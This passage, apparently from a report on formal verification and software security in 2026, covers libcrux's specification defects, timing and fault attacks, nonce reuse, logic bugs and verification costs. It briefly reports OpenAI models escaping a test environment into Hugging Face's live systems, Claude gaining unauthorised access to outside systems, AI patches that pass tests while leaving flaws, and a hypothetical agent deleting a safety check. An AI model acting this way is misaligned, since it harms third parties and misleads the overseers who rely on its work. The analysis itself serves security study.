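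One defect concerned the key-exchange standard ML-KEM. To save space, ML-KEM shrinks numbers between 0 and 3328 to *d* bits, and later expands them again with this formula:

> Decompress(*y*) = 3329 · *y* / 2^*d*, rounded to the nearest whole number

A program that discards the remainder when it divides by N can round to the nearest whole number by adding N/2 first. Here N is 2^*d*, so the program should add 2^(*d*−1). Cryspen's specification added 1664, which is half of 3329, rounded down, and belongs in the formula for shrinking. With *d* = 4 and *y* = 0, the specification gives 1664/16 = 104 instead of 0.

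The Rust code used the right constant but the specification did not, so trying to prove that they matched should have exposed the mistake. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), nobody noticed because the build was set to make F* accept that part without proof, while the project's status page listed it as verified. Another module contained a false lemma that 12-bit numbers fit into one bit, and the build skipped that module's proofs by default because they were slow.

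On the same day, Cryspen's chief research scientist described the library's limits in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He writes that libcrux is still a pre-release, that its guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He also writes that every change has to pass verification again before the team merges it, while Symbolic Software found no automatic check that ever included the slow modules. Both statements can be true, because a build can succeed even when it skips a proof.

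Cryspen issued an advisory that day, GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), with fixes for several defects. It credited Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software with reporting two of them. Cryspen has also begun rewriting its documentation. The running code was correct in all three places, so the faulty specifications and the false lemma did no direct harm to users. But they matter to anyone who chose libcrux because of its status page, since most users have no other way to tell which proofs exist.

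*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 defects in the two libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum encryption. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of AWS's cryptographic library and found the same kinds of gap in both, but the developers differed greatly in how systematically they documented the gaps and reran their proofs. Blocking a release whenever the build has skipped a proof would take little effort.

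### Time, faults and threads

Even a proof that somebody has run and read is about a model of the machine. Models usually leave out time. Suppose a program has to pick *a* or *b* according to a secret bit. Cryptographers avoid an "if", because its two branches can take different times, and write this instead:

> result = (mask AND *a*) OR (NOT mask AND *b*)

The mask is all ones or all zeros, and the processor does the same work in both cases. A compiler may recognise that this expression picks one of two values and replace it with a jump. Both versions return the same result, so a proof of functional correctness holds for both, but an attacker who can measure the running time precisely may now learn the secret. Bhargavan calls this a systematic problem. Cryspen tries to reduce it through careful coding but offers no proof about the compiled program.

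A proof about machine code can close this gap. Code is usually called constant-time if two runs with the same public inputs and different secrets execute the same instructions in the same order and access the same memory addresses. Verified Garbage, the AI-written library, includes a proof that its assembly code is constant-time under its processor models. But real processors guess which way a jump will go and start executing instructions before they know. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, extract secrets from the traces that wrong guesses leave behind. A model that executes instructions one at a time leaves out this guessing, so a proof based on it doesn't cover these attacks.

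Models also assume that hardware works, which Rowhammer attacks disprove by flipping bits in memory. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that a single error can reveal an RSA signing key. The public key contains N = *p* · *q*, and anyone who can find the primes *p* and *q* can forge signatures. A correct signature *s* on a message *m* satisfies *s*^*e* = *m* modulo N, where *e* is public. To save time, most programs calculate *s* modulo *p* and modulo *q* separately and combine the results. If a fault spoils only the part modulo *p*, the faulty signature *s*′ still satisfies the equation modulo *q*. So *s*′^*e* − *m* is divisible by *q* and not by *p*, and an attacker who knows the message can calculate

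> greatest common divisor of (*s*′^*e* − *m*) and N = *q*

The standard defence is for the program to check its own signature before sending it. In a model without faults, this check always passes, so it looks unnecessary. An AI agent told to speed up the code could delete the check, and the correctness proof would still succeed.

Proofs also commonly leave out threads. If two threads each read a counter that stands at 5, add 1 and write the result back, the counter can end at 6 instead of 7. A proof that covers one thread at a time misses this error. None of the three systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied used several threads, so those systems' proofs avoided the problem. The xv6 proof shows that agents can now handle eight cores in a proof, at least for a small teaching system.

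### Joining verified parts

Suppose one component has a proof that its output satisfies G, and the next has a proof that it works for any input that satisfies R. The combination is safe only if

> G implies R

and if any code in between preserves G. Often nobody proves this. For instance, security proofs for common ciphers assume that the caller never uses the same nonce, a number that should be new for each message, twice with the same key. According to Symbolic Software, hpke-rs generated nonces from a 32-bit counter that returned to zero after 2³² messages without any warning. Many ciphers, including ChaCha20, combine each message with a keystream *k* that depends only on the key and the nonce. If the nonce repeats, so does *k*:

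> *c*₁ = *m*₁ ⊕ *k* and *c*₂ = *m*₂ ⊕ *k*, so *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂

Here ⊕ is addition of bits without carrying. An eavesdropper who knows or guesses one message can then read the other. At 1,000 messages a second under one key, the counter would wrap after about 50 days. A correct proof of the cipher wouldn't prevent this, because the caller has broken a condition the proof depends on.

Libcrux had a milder example. It wraps some signature code from HACL*, Project Everest's verified library, in unverified Rust. The wrapper repeated a key preparation step, and Cryspen had to remove the duplicate.

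Proofs in different tools are hard to join even when each is correct. Programmers write fast cryptographic code in the language Jasmin and usually prove it correct in the proof assistant EasyCrypt. EasyCrypt suits large arguments built from reusable parts, but proofs about routines for a specific processor become very laborious. CryptoLine handles such routines semi-automatically, but EasyCrypt can't use its results. *Jazzline* (Yang, 2026) connects the two tools by translating an annotated Jasmin routine into CryptoLine and bringing the result back as one step of the larger proof. Most of the complex steps in the translation have their own proofs.

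An unproved translator adds to the trusted computing base. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports places where the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust into F* changes the meaning of the code. The recent proofs about whole compiled programs avoid much of this risk because one theorem in one proof assistant covers the library, the wrapper and the compiler's output.

### Has verified software had fewer defects?

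In these studies, proved parts had very few defects of the kind the proofs address. Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in how the three verified systems implemented their protocols, although they looked specifically for them. They counted 12 such mistakes in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, with at least one in each. Random tests of C compilers in 2011 gave a similar result for CompCert's verified passes.

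Fonseca and colleagues suggest that an unverified component fails if its code is wrong, while a proved component fails only if its code is wrong and the specification or verifier has a matching mistake that hides the error. Libcrux illustrates this because its specification was wrong but its code was right.

These counts aren't a fair comparison, as Fonseca and colleagues warn. The unverified systems were mostly much larger, had far more features and served many users, whose reports supplied the bugs. The verified ones were prototypes that a few researchers examined by hand. Lean-zip's clean record reflects the language as much as the theorems, because Lean rules out most memory errors in any program, proved or not. Even the unverified archive parser had no memory errors of its own.

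HACL* has the longest record of any verified code in wide use. Bhargavan reports that in nine years the team twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the supporting C code, which is about 1,800 lines long, compared with 135,000 lines of generated code. This is a maintainer's own account and gives no comparable count for an unverified library, but it is hard to explain why bugs would be concentrated in such a small part of the code unless the proofs work.

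There is no good evidence that defects remaining after proof are milder. Nine of the eleven bugs in and around the shim layers made servers crash or hang, and one permanently lost data. A reused nonce in hpke-rs could expose messages. The remaining defects are fewer and easier to locate, but attackers can look in the same places.

A fair test would give the same AI model the same time and budget to break each of two libraries that implement the same standard, one verified and one only tested. Models can now run millions of tests over a weekend, so the experiment would not cost much. Until someone runs it, the claim that a verified product as a whole fails less often rests on a plausible argument and a few uneven comparisons.

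## What would wider verification change for the security of AI-built infrastructure?

AI agents write a growing share of new code, and attackers use other agents to break into the systems that run it. Anthropic found in 2026 that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Checked proofs look like a good substitute for review because people can't review code as fast as agents write it, but how much they would improve security depends on how attackers get in.

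### Faster tools on both sides

Finding bugs became much faster in 2026. According to Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Linux kernel developers also patched over a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Attackers can use the same skill. *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attack chains that Anthropic built with an unreleased model. One lets an attacker run code on a computer after a single click in Chrome, and another does so on Linux without a click.

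In early November, British officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But these attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected interface, which an agent can find in minutes. The NCSC said good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

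That may not last. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the exercise contained no planted flaw.

### What a proof takes away from an attacker

The table sorts attacks by what a proof could do about them.

| Way in | Example | What a proof could do |
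|---|---|---|
| Memory errors and crashes | Heartbleed | Rule them out in the build that the theorem covers |
| Broken isolation | OpenAI models that escaped a test environment | Rule out flaws in the isolating software, if the hardware behaves as modelled |
| Protocol flaws | An attack on a draft of TLS 1.3 | Rule them out in the design, and in the code if the proof extends that far |
| Logic errors | A password reset that accepts another user's code | Rule out violations of rules that somebody has written down |
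| Wrong configuration | Claude test environments left open to the internet | Check the settings against a stated rule |
| Stolen or forgotten credentials | The forgotten keys in the NCSC's warning | Limit what a key can open, but not prevent its theft |
| Deceived staff | The Binance theft | Limit the damage, but not prevent the deception |

TLS is the protocol behind secure web connections. Researchers using formal verification helped to find the flaw, which would have let an attacker impersonate a client, while the standard was still a draft, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*

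Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A proof about the isolating software might have exposed that vulnerability.

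Anthropic's own incidents had a different cause. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude then gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Verified isolation software would not have helped if someone had configured it to allow the connection. A useful check would have tested whether any route led from the test machine to a public address. Such a check can cover every route before a test starts, as AWS's tools do for access policies. Anthropic instead had to search transcripts afterwards. Its first scan covered about 141,000 and missed one of the four incidents, and the next covered about 481 million.

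Neither kind of proof would have prevented the start of the Binance theft in October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hackers used the interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the company's internal AI tools. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers. Even if the original developer tool had been verified, the proof would not have covered the tampered copy.

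Proof can limit the damage done with valid credentials. A company could require that no employee's credentials, and no tool acting for that employee, can move more than a fixed amount of money. An SMT solver could then check this rule against every combination of access policies. The same limit is useful for AI agents, because an agent with valid credentials can follow a malicious instruction even when all the software around it works as specified.

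A made-up example shows why removing one class of attack may do little for a single company. Suppose its yearly risk of a break-in is 5% through a memory error, 10% through a forgotten key and 10% through a deceived employee, all independent. Then the chance of at least one break-in is:

> with memory errors: 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 23%
>
> without memory errors: 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

Attackers may also switch to the routes that verification leaves open, which would shrink the gain further. But a memory error in a widely used library can expose thousands of companies on the same day, while deceiving an employee exposes one company at a time. So wider verification would probably do more to prevent mass attacks than to protect any particular company.

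### Logic bugs and the limits of "never crashes"

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. A testing oracle is a way to recognise that a run has gone wrong. Fuzzing works on so many libraries because a crash is an oracle for almost any program, but logic bugs rarely cause a crash.

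Here is an invented example, a function that resets a forgotten password:

```
reset(account, code, new_password):
    if code in issued_codes and not expired(code):
        set_password(account, new_password)
```

An attacker asks for a code for their own account, then submits it with someone else's account name. The code is genuine and has not expired, so the function gives the attacker control of the other account. It does this without any memory error, and a theorem that it never crashes would be true. The missing rule is:

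> if reset changes the password of account *a*, then *code* was issued to *a*

An agent that tried to prove that the function obeys this rule would fail, because nothing in the function connects the code to the account, and the failure would lead the agent to the attack. But someone has to state the rule first, and it catches only one mistake. A function that obeyed it could still accept the same code twice, and preventing that requires another rule.

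*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties, which are rules every program should follow, such as memory safety, from arbitrary properties, which are rules specific to one program. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs about 123 libraries mostly concern universal properties. The password rule is an arbitrary property, and nobody can generate it without knowing what the program is for.

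AI models may often be able to guess such rules. In its December study, Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, first on known bugs and then on undiscovered ones. The simplest methods worked best. In earlier research, Anthropic built an agent that infers properties of code from type annotations, comments and function names, then writes tests that check them on many generated inputs. Such an agent could plausibly infer that a reset code should belong to the account it resets.

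This is encouraging for specification, because a model that recognises a broken rule can probably also write that rule down for a proof. It also weakens the case for doing the proof, if asking a model to look for logic bugs finds most of them at much lower cost. But such a search can't establish that no violation remains.

### The layers beneath an AI agent

An AI agent that runs code in the cloud depends on software that isolates it from other customers, encrypts its connections and decides which data it may read. Underneath are the compilers and libraries that all of these use. Verification has got much further in some of these layers than in others:

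| Layer | In use today | Demonstrated | Proposed or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | seL4 in some defence systems; proofs of key properties of Firecracker | xv6 kernel on eight cores | Full proofs of Firecracker and KVM |
| Cryptography | HACL*, Apple's post-quantum code | Signal's one-to-one messages | A verified replacement for OpenSSL that is easy to adopt |
| Access policies | AWS's policy checks and authorization engine | Solver-checked models of other policy systems | One check across all the services an agent can use |
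| Compilers | CompCert in a few products; Alive2 for LLVM | An AI-written proof for one CertiRocq pass | Proofs for machine-learning compilers |
| Libraries | EverParse in Azure | No-crash proofs for 123 libraries | The same proofs for the builds people run |

Isolation is the security property that matters most for agents, because it has to hold even if the agent behaves badly. It also has the widest gap between research and daily use. Firecracker, AWS's virtual machine software, relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that lets virtual machines share a processor. A full proof about Firecracker would still have to assume that KVM is correct. According to the cyber-resilience analysis, KVM has about 150,000 lines of code, three times as many as Firecracker, and AWS, Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud all use it. A kernel designed for proof, such as seL4, avoids this dependency but would have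 to replace software that cloud companies have tuned for years.

Alive2 takes a function before and after an optimisation by the LLVM compiler and tries to prove that the change preserved the function's meaning, checking loops only up to a limited number of passes. It does not prove the compiler itself correct. Like the equivalence checkers that chip makers use, it needs no hand-written specification. Compiler engineers use it for everyday work, and by 2021 more than 600 LLVM bug reports and discussions linked to it, according to *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* (Regehr and Livinskii, 2021).

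Compilers for AI models have much less protection. They translate a model's calculations into instructions for graphics processors and other AI chips, and an error could change a model's output without causing a crash. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026), who has worked on such compilers for a decade at Google, Waymo and OpenAI, describes using AI models to search for wrong translations, which could cost $10,000 in an afternoon. After Anthropic released a better model, preliminary tests suggested that finding each medium-to-high severity bug cost perhaps a fifth as much, with very large uncertainty. These searches can find bugs but can't prove that none remain. Checking translations one at a time, as Alive2 does, looks like a realistic next step because it doesn't require a proof of the whole compiler.

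Proofs about separate layers would also have to fit together, because a correct access policy does not protect data if the isolation layer lets one customer read another's memory.

### What a public programme could buy

Galois, which sells formal methods work and so has an interest in promoting it, argues that defenders lose a race to find bugs because they must find every bug, while attackers need only one. It proposes a joint effort to build benchmarks that measure how well AI does verification, improve the tools, and verify critical systems, including AI infrastructure. The cyber-resilience analysis supports a similar programme with an economic argument that doesn't depend on who does the work. Everyone who uses an open-source library benefits from a proof about it, but its maintainers bear most of the cost, so no single organisation has much reason to pay for one.

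The analysis also estimates costs. It starts from seL4, where about 10,000 lines took 20 person-years, and assumes that proof effort grows with the square of the code's size. If AI speeds up the work by a factor *s*, a program of *n* lines takes:

> person-years = 20 × (*n* / 10,000)² / *s*

By this formula, verifying Linux, which has about 40 million lines, would take 320 million person-years without AI. Browsers are out of reach too. The analysis therefore suggests smaller targets that many systems share, and predicts that AI will speed up proof by 3 to 10 times over the next few years. The table applies the formula to the five suggested targets, assuming a tenfold speed-up. The last column instead assumes that effort grows in proportion to size.

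| Target | Lines of code | Person-years, square law | Person-years, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 50,000 | 50 | 10 |
| zlib (compression) | 55,000 | 61 | 11 |
| libcurl (data transfer) | 149,000 | 444 | 30 |
| KVM | 150,000 | 450 | 30 |
| SQLite (database) | 156,000 | 487 | 31 |
| All five | 560,000 | about 1,490 | 112 |

At $200,000 per person-year, the five would cost about $300 million under the square law and $22 million under the proportional one. A large public or charitable programme could fund either. The OpenAI Foundation alone may commit up to billions of dollars to making society more resilient to AI, according to the same analysis. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that software failures cost the United States $1.56 trillion in 2022, but no one knows how much of that proofs could have prevented.

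The estimates depend more on which column is nearer the truth than on the exact speed-up. The square law comes from proofs that people wrote, and the analysis describes its cost estimate as a single data point. Separation logic, which the xv6 project used, should bring costs closer to the proportional column. For weaker properties such as "never crashes", both columns are probably far too high, since the proofs about 123 libraries took only weeks. The estimates also leave out specifications, maintenance and persuading people to use the result.

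The analysis describes two kinds of bet a funder could make. One is to improve AI's verification skills enough to make projects of over a million lines feasible, which might fail completely. The other is to pay for proofs of small, widely used programs and plan from the start how users will adopt them. The second looks better after 2026, because AI companies are already paying for the first but have much less reason to maintain a small library like zlib for the next ten years.

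Better measurement would help with both. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* describes two projects, Metron and Praxis, that test how well models reason about code and use that reasoning to strengthen existing programs. It says benchmarks should include tasks the models have never seen, since public proofs may be in their training data, as well as concurrency, vague specifications and code that keeps changing. A funder would want results from such benchmarks before promising a verified KVM by a particular date.

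Governments have supported formal methods in principle. Bernardi and colleagues quote a White House report that says formal methods can "eliminate, not just mitigate, entire bug classes". Public funding has also sustained work on seL4's proofs for years, though seL4 is small and most of its known users have unusually strict requirements.

### Reasons not to rely on proof

Some of the most exposed software is also the hardest to verify. COBOL, a language from around 1960, still runs much of finance and government. Each vendor added its own extensions, so each version needs its own mathematical definition. The cyber-resilience analysis cites a 1990s attempt whose developers said it applied to only 40% of the language. Proving properties of the compiled program avoids the language problem but requires a model of the machine it runs on. The 2026 proofs modelled RISC-V, x86 and Arm. Even with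 a model, people who no longer know what the program is meant to do would struggle to specify more than the absence of crashes.

Verified replacements also spread slowly. Researchers developed miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, over ten years, but few people use it. Its interface differs from OpenSSL's, so developers would have to rewrite parts of their applications to switch. Even for HACL*, the style of the generated code was an obstacle to adoption in Firefox. Operators of power and water systems can hesitate to install even critical security patches, because every change risks an interruption. Verifying a library in place, as Anthropic and Theorem did, avoids most of the work of switching.

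Memory-safe languages remove the largest class of vulnerabilities with less work than formal verification. The cyber-resilience analysis attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory errors, a figure usually quoted for large C and C++ codebases. Rust's type rules prevent most of these errors, and nobody has to repair a proof when the code changes. ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) predicts that AI will make it much easier to move old C and C++ code to such languages. ISRG, the nonprofit behind the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, is not neutral because it runs a project that promotes memory safety. Still, the argument for memory-safe languages is sound for new code.

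Proof can still make Rust code more secure. An out-of-range access in Rust normally stops the program, so an attacker can use it to cause an outage. A proof that the program never crashes rules this out. Proof is also useful for Rust's `unsafe` blocks, where the compiler doesn't enforce all of its safety rules. But a company choosing how to write a new service will get more security per dollar from writing it in Rust than from writing it in C and verifying it.

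AI audits are also cheap. ISRG guesses that projects with enough money and motivation could remove perhaps 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. It expects most other projects to become extremely vulnerable, since attackers can run the same audits. Some of these projects can't afford the models, and others can't update their users quickly.

It is hard to know when an audit is finished. Google's Project Zero compared an AI system, BigSleep, with a fuzzer, Fuzzilli, on the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, reports that BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities in six months and Fuzzilli 37, with an overlap of 25%. Separate experiments put the overlap nearer 60%. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake from two catches and the number of fish caught both times, and the same formula gives:

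> total vulnerabilities ≈ 45 × 37 / (number that both tools found)

If the overlap is the share of all distinct bugs that both tools found, 25% implies that they share about 16 and that about 36 remain undiscovered. At 60%, they share about 31 and only about 3 remain. The formula assumes that the tools search independently and that all bugs are equally easy to find. Neither assumption is true, so I wouldn't trust either estimate. Groß concludes that companies should use both methods. The main problem for security is that nobody can tell by running the tools whether 3 bugs remain or 36. A proof settles whether any remain, but only for the property and the build it covers.

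Finding bugs also creates work for the people who fix them. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reports that Microsoft struggled to fix bugs as fast as they came in. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (2026), Keles describes filing more than 500 bug reports in a month and beginning to wonder whether cases that billions of users had never hit were worth a maintainer's time.

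Developers also can't safely leave all the fixing to AI. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious vulnerabilities under varying conditions. Few patches closed every known way to exploit the flaw without breaking anything else. Some added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Newer models may do better, and six difficult vulnerabilities are not a typical sample. But proof is well suited to catching such incomplete patches, because a theorem about every input does not hold if one route to the flaw is still open. Proving a property after each security patch would take much less work than verifying a whole product, and would speed up patching instead of competing with it.

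The NCSC's findings suggest that most organisations should remove forgotten keys, close unnecessary connections to the internet and install updates quickly before they pay for any proof. Organisations whose code is widely installed are best placed to pay for proofs.

### Demonstrations and routine use in 2026

Formal checks of access policies, cryptography and chip designs were already routine before AI agents could write proofs. In each case, a company that profits from the result pays for most of the work.

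The large AI-written proofs of 2026 are still demonstrations. The proofs about 123 libraries and part of Signal also served as advertising for the companies' models and tools. A library becomes safer for its users when its maintainers adopt the patches and someone verifies the next release. There is less incentive to do that than to announce the first proof.

Much of the help offered to open-source projects is for finding bugs. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists an opt-in service that searches open-source software for vulnerabilities, and ISRG points projects that can't afford AI models to the funding programme Alpha-Omega and to Claude for OSS. These programmes could also pay for proofs, since they already have a relationship with the projects. Many of the projects also maintain fuzz harnesses that a system like OSS-Verify could turn into theorems.

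Security auditors have begun to use formal methods in paid work, but with the modest aim of finding places where an expected property may fail. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) explains that the company does this with tools such as Lean and the solver cvc5. A human auditor then traces each failure back to the original code, because the mistake may be in the model. Building the model also helps auditors see which parts of the software it leaves out, such as network code or the reading of stored data, and they spend more of their manual effort on those parts.

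Least Authority doesn't sell the result as high assurance, because an audit lasts a few weeks, the client's code is usually young and changes often, and many clients have no precise specification. The tools that translate code into a proof assistant are also mostly unverified. The company warns that a client who hears only that an audit "used formal verification" could wrongly believe that the whole product had been proved correct. Its practice suggests that formal methods may first spread in ordinary software as a better way to look for bugs, paid for like any other audit, with guarantees reserved for the few components whose specifications are stable enough for a proof.
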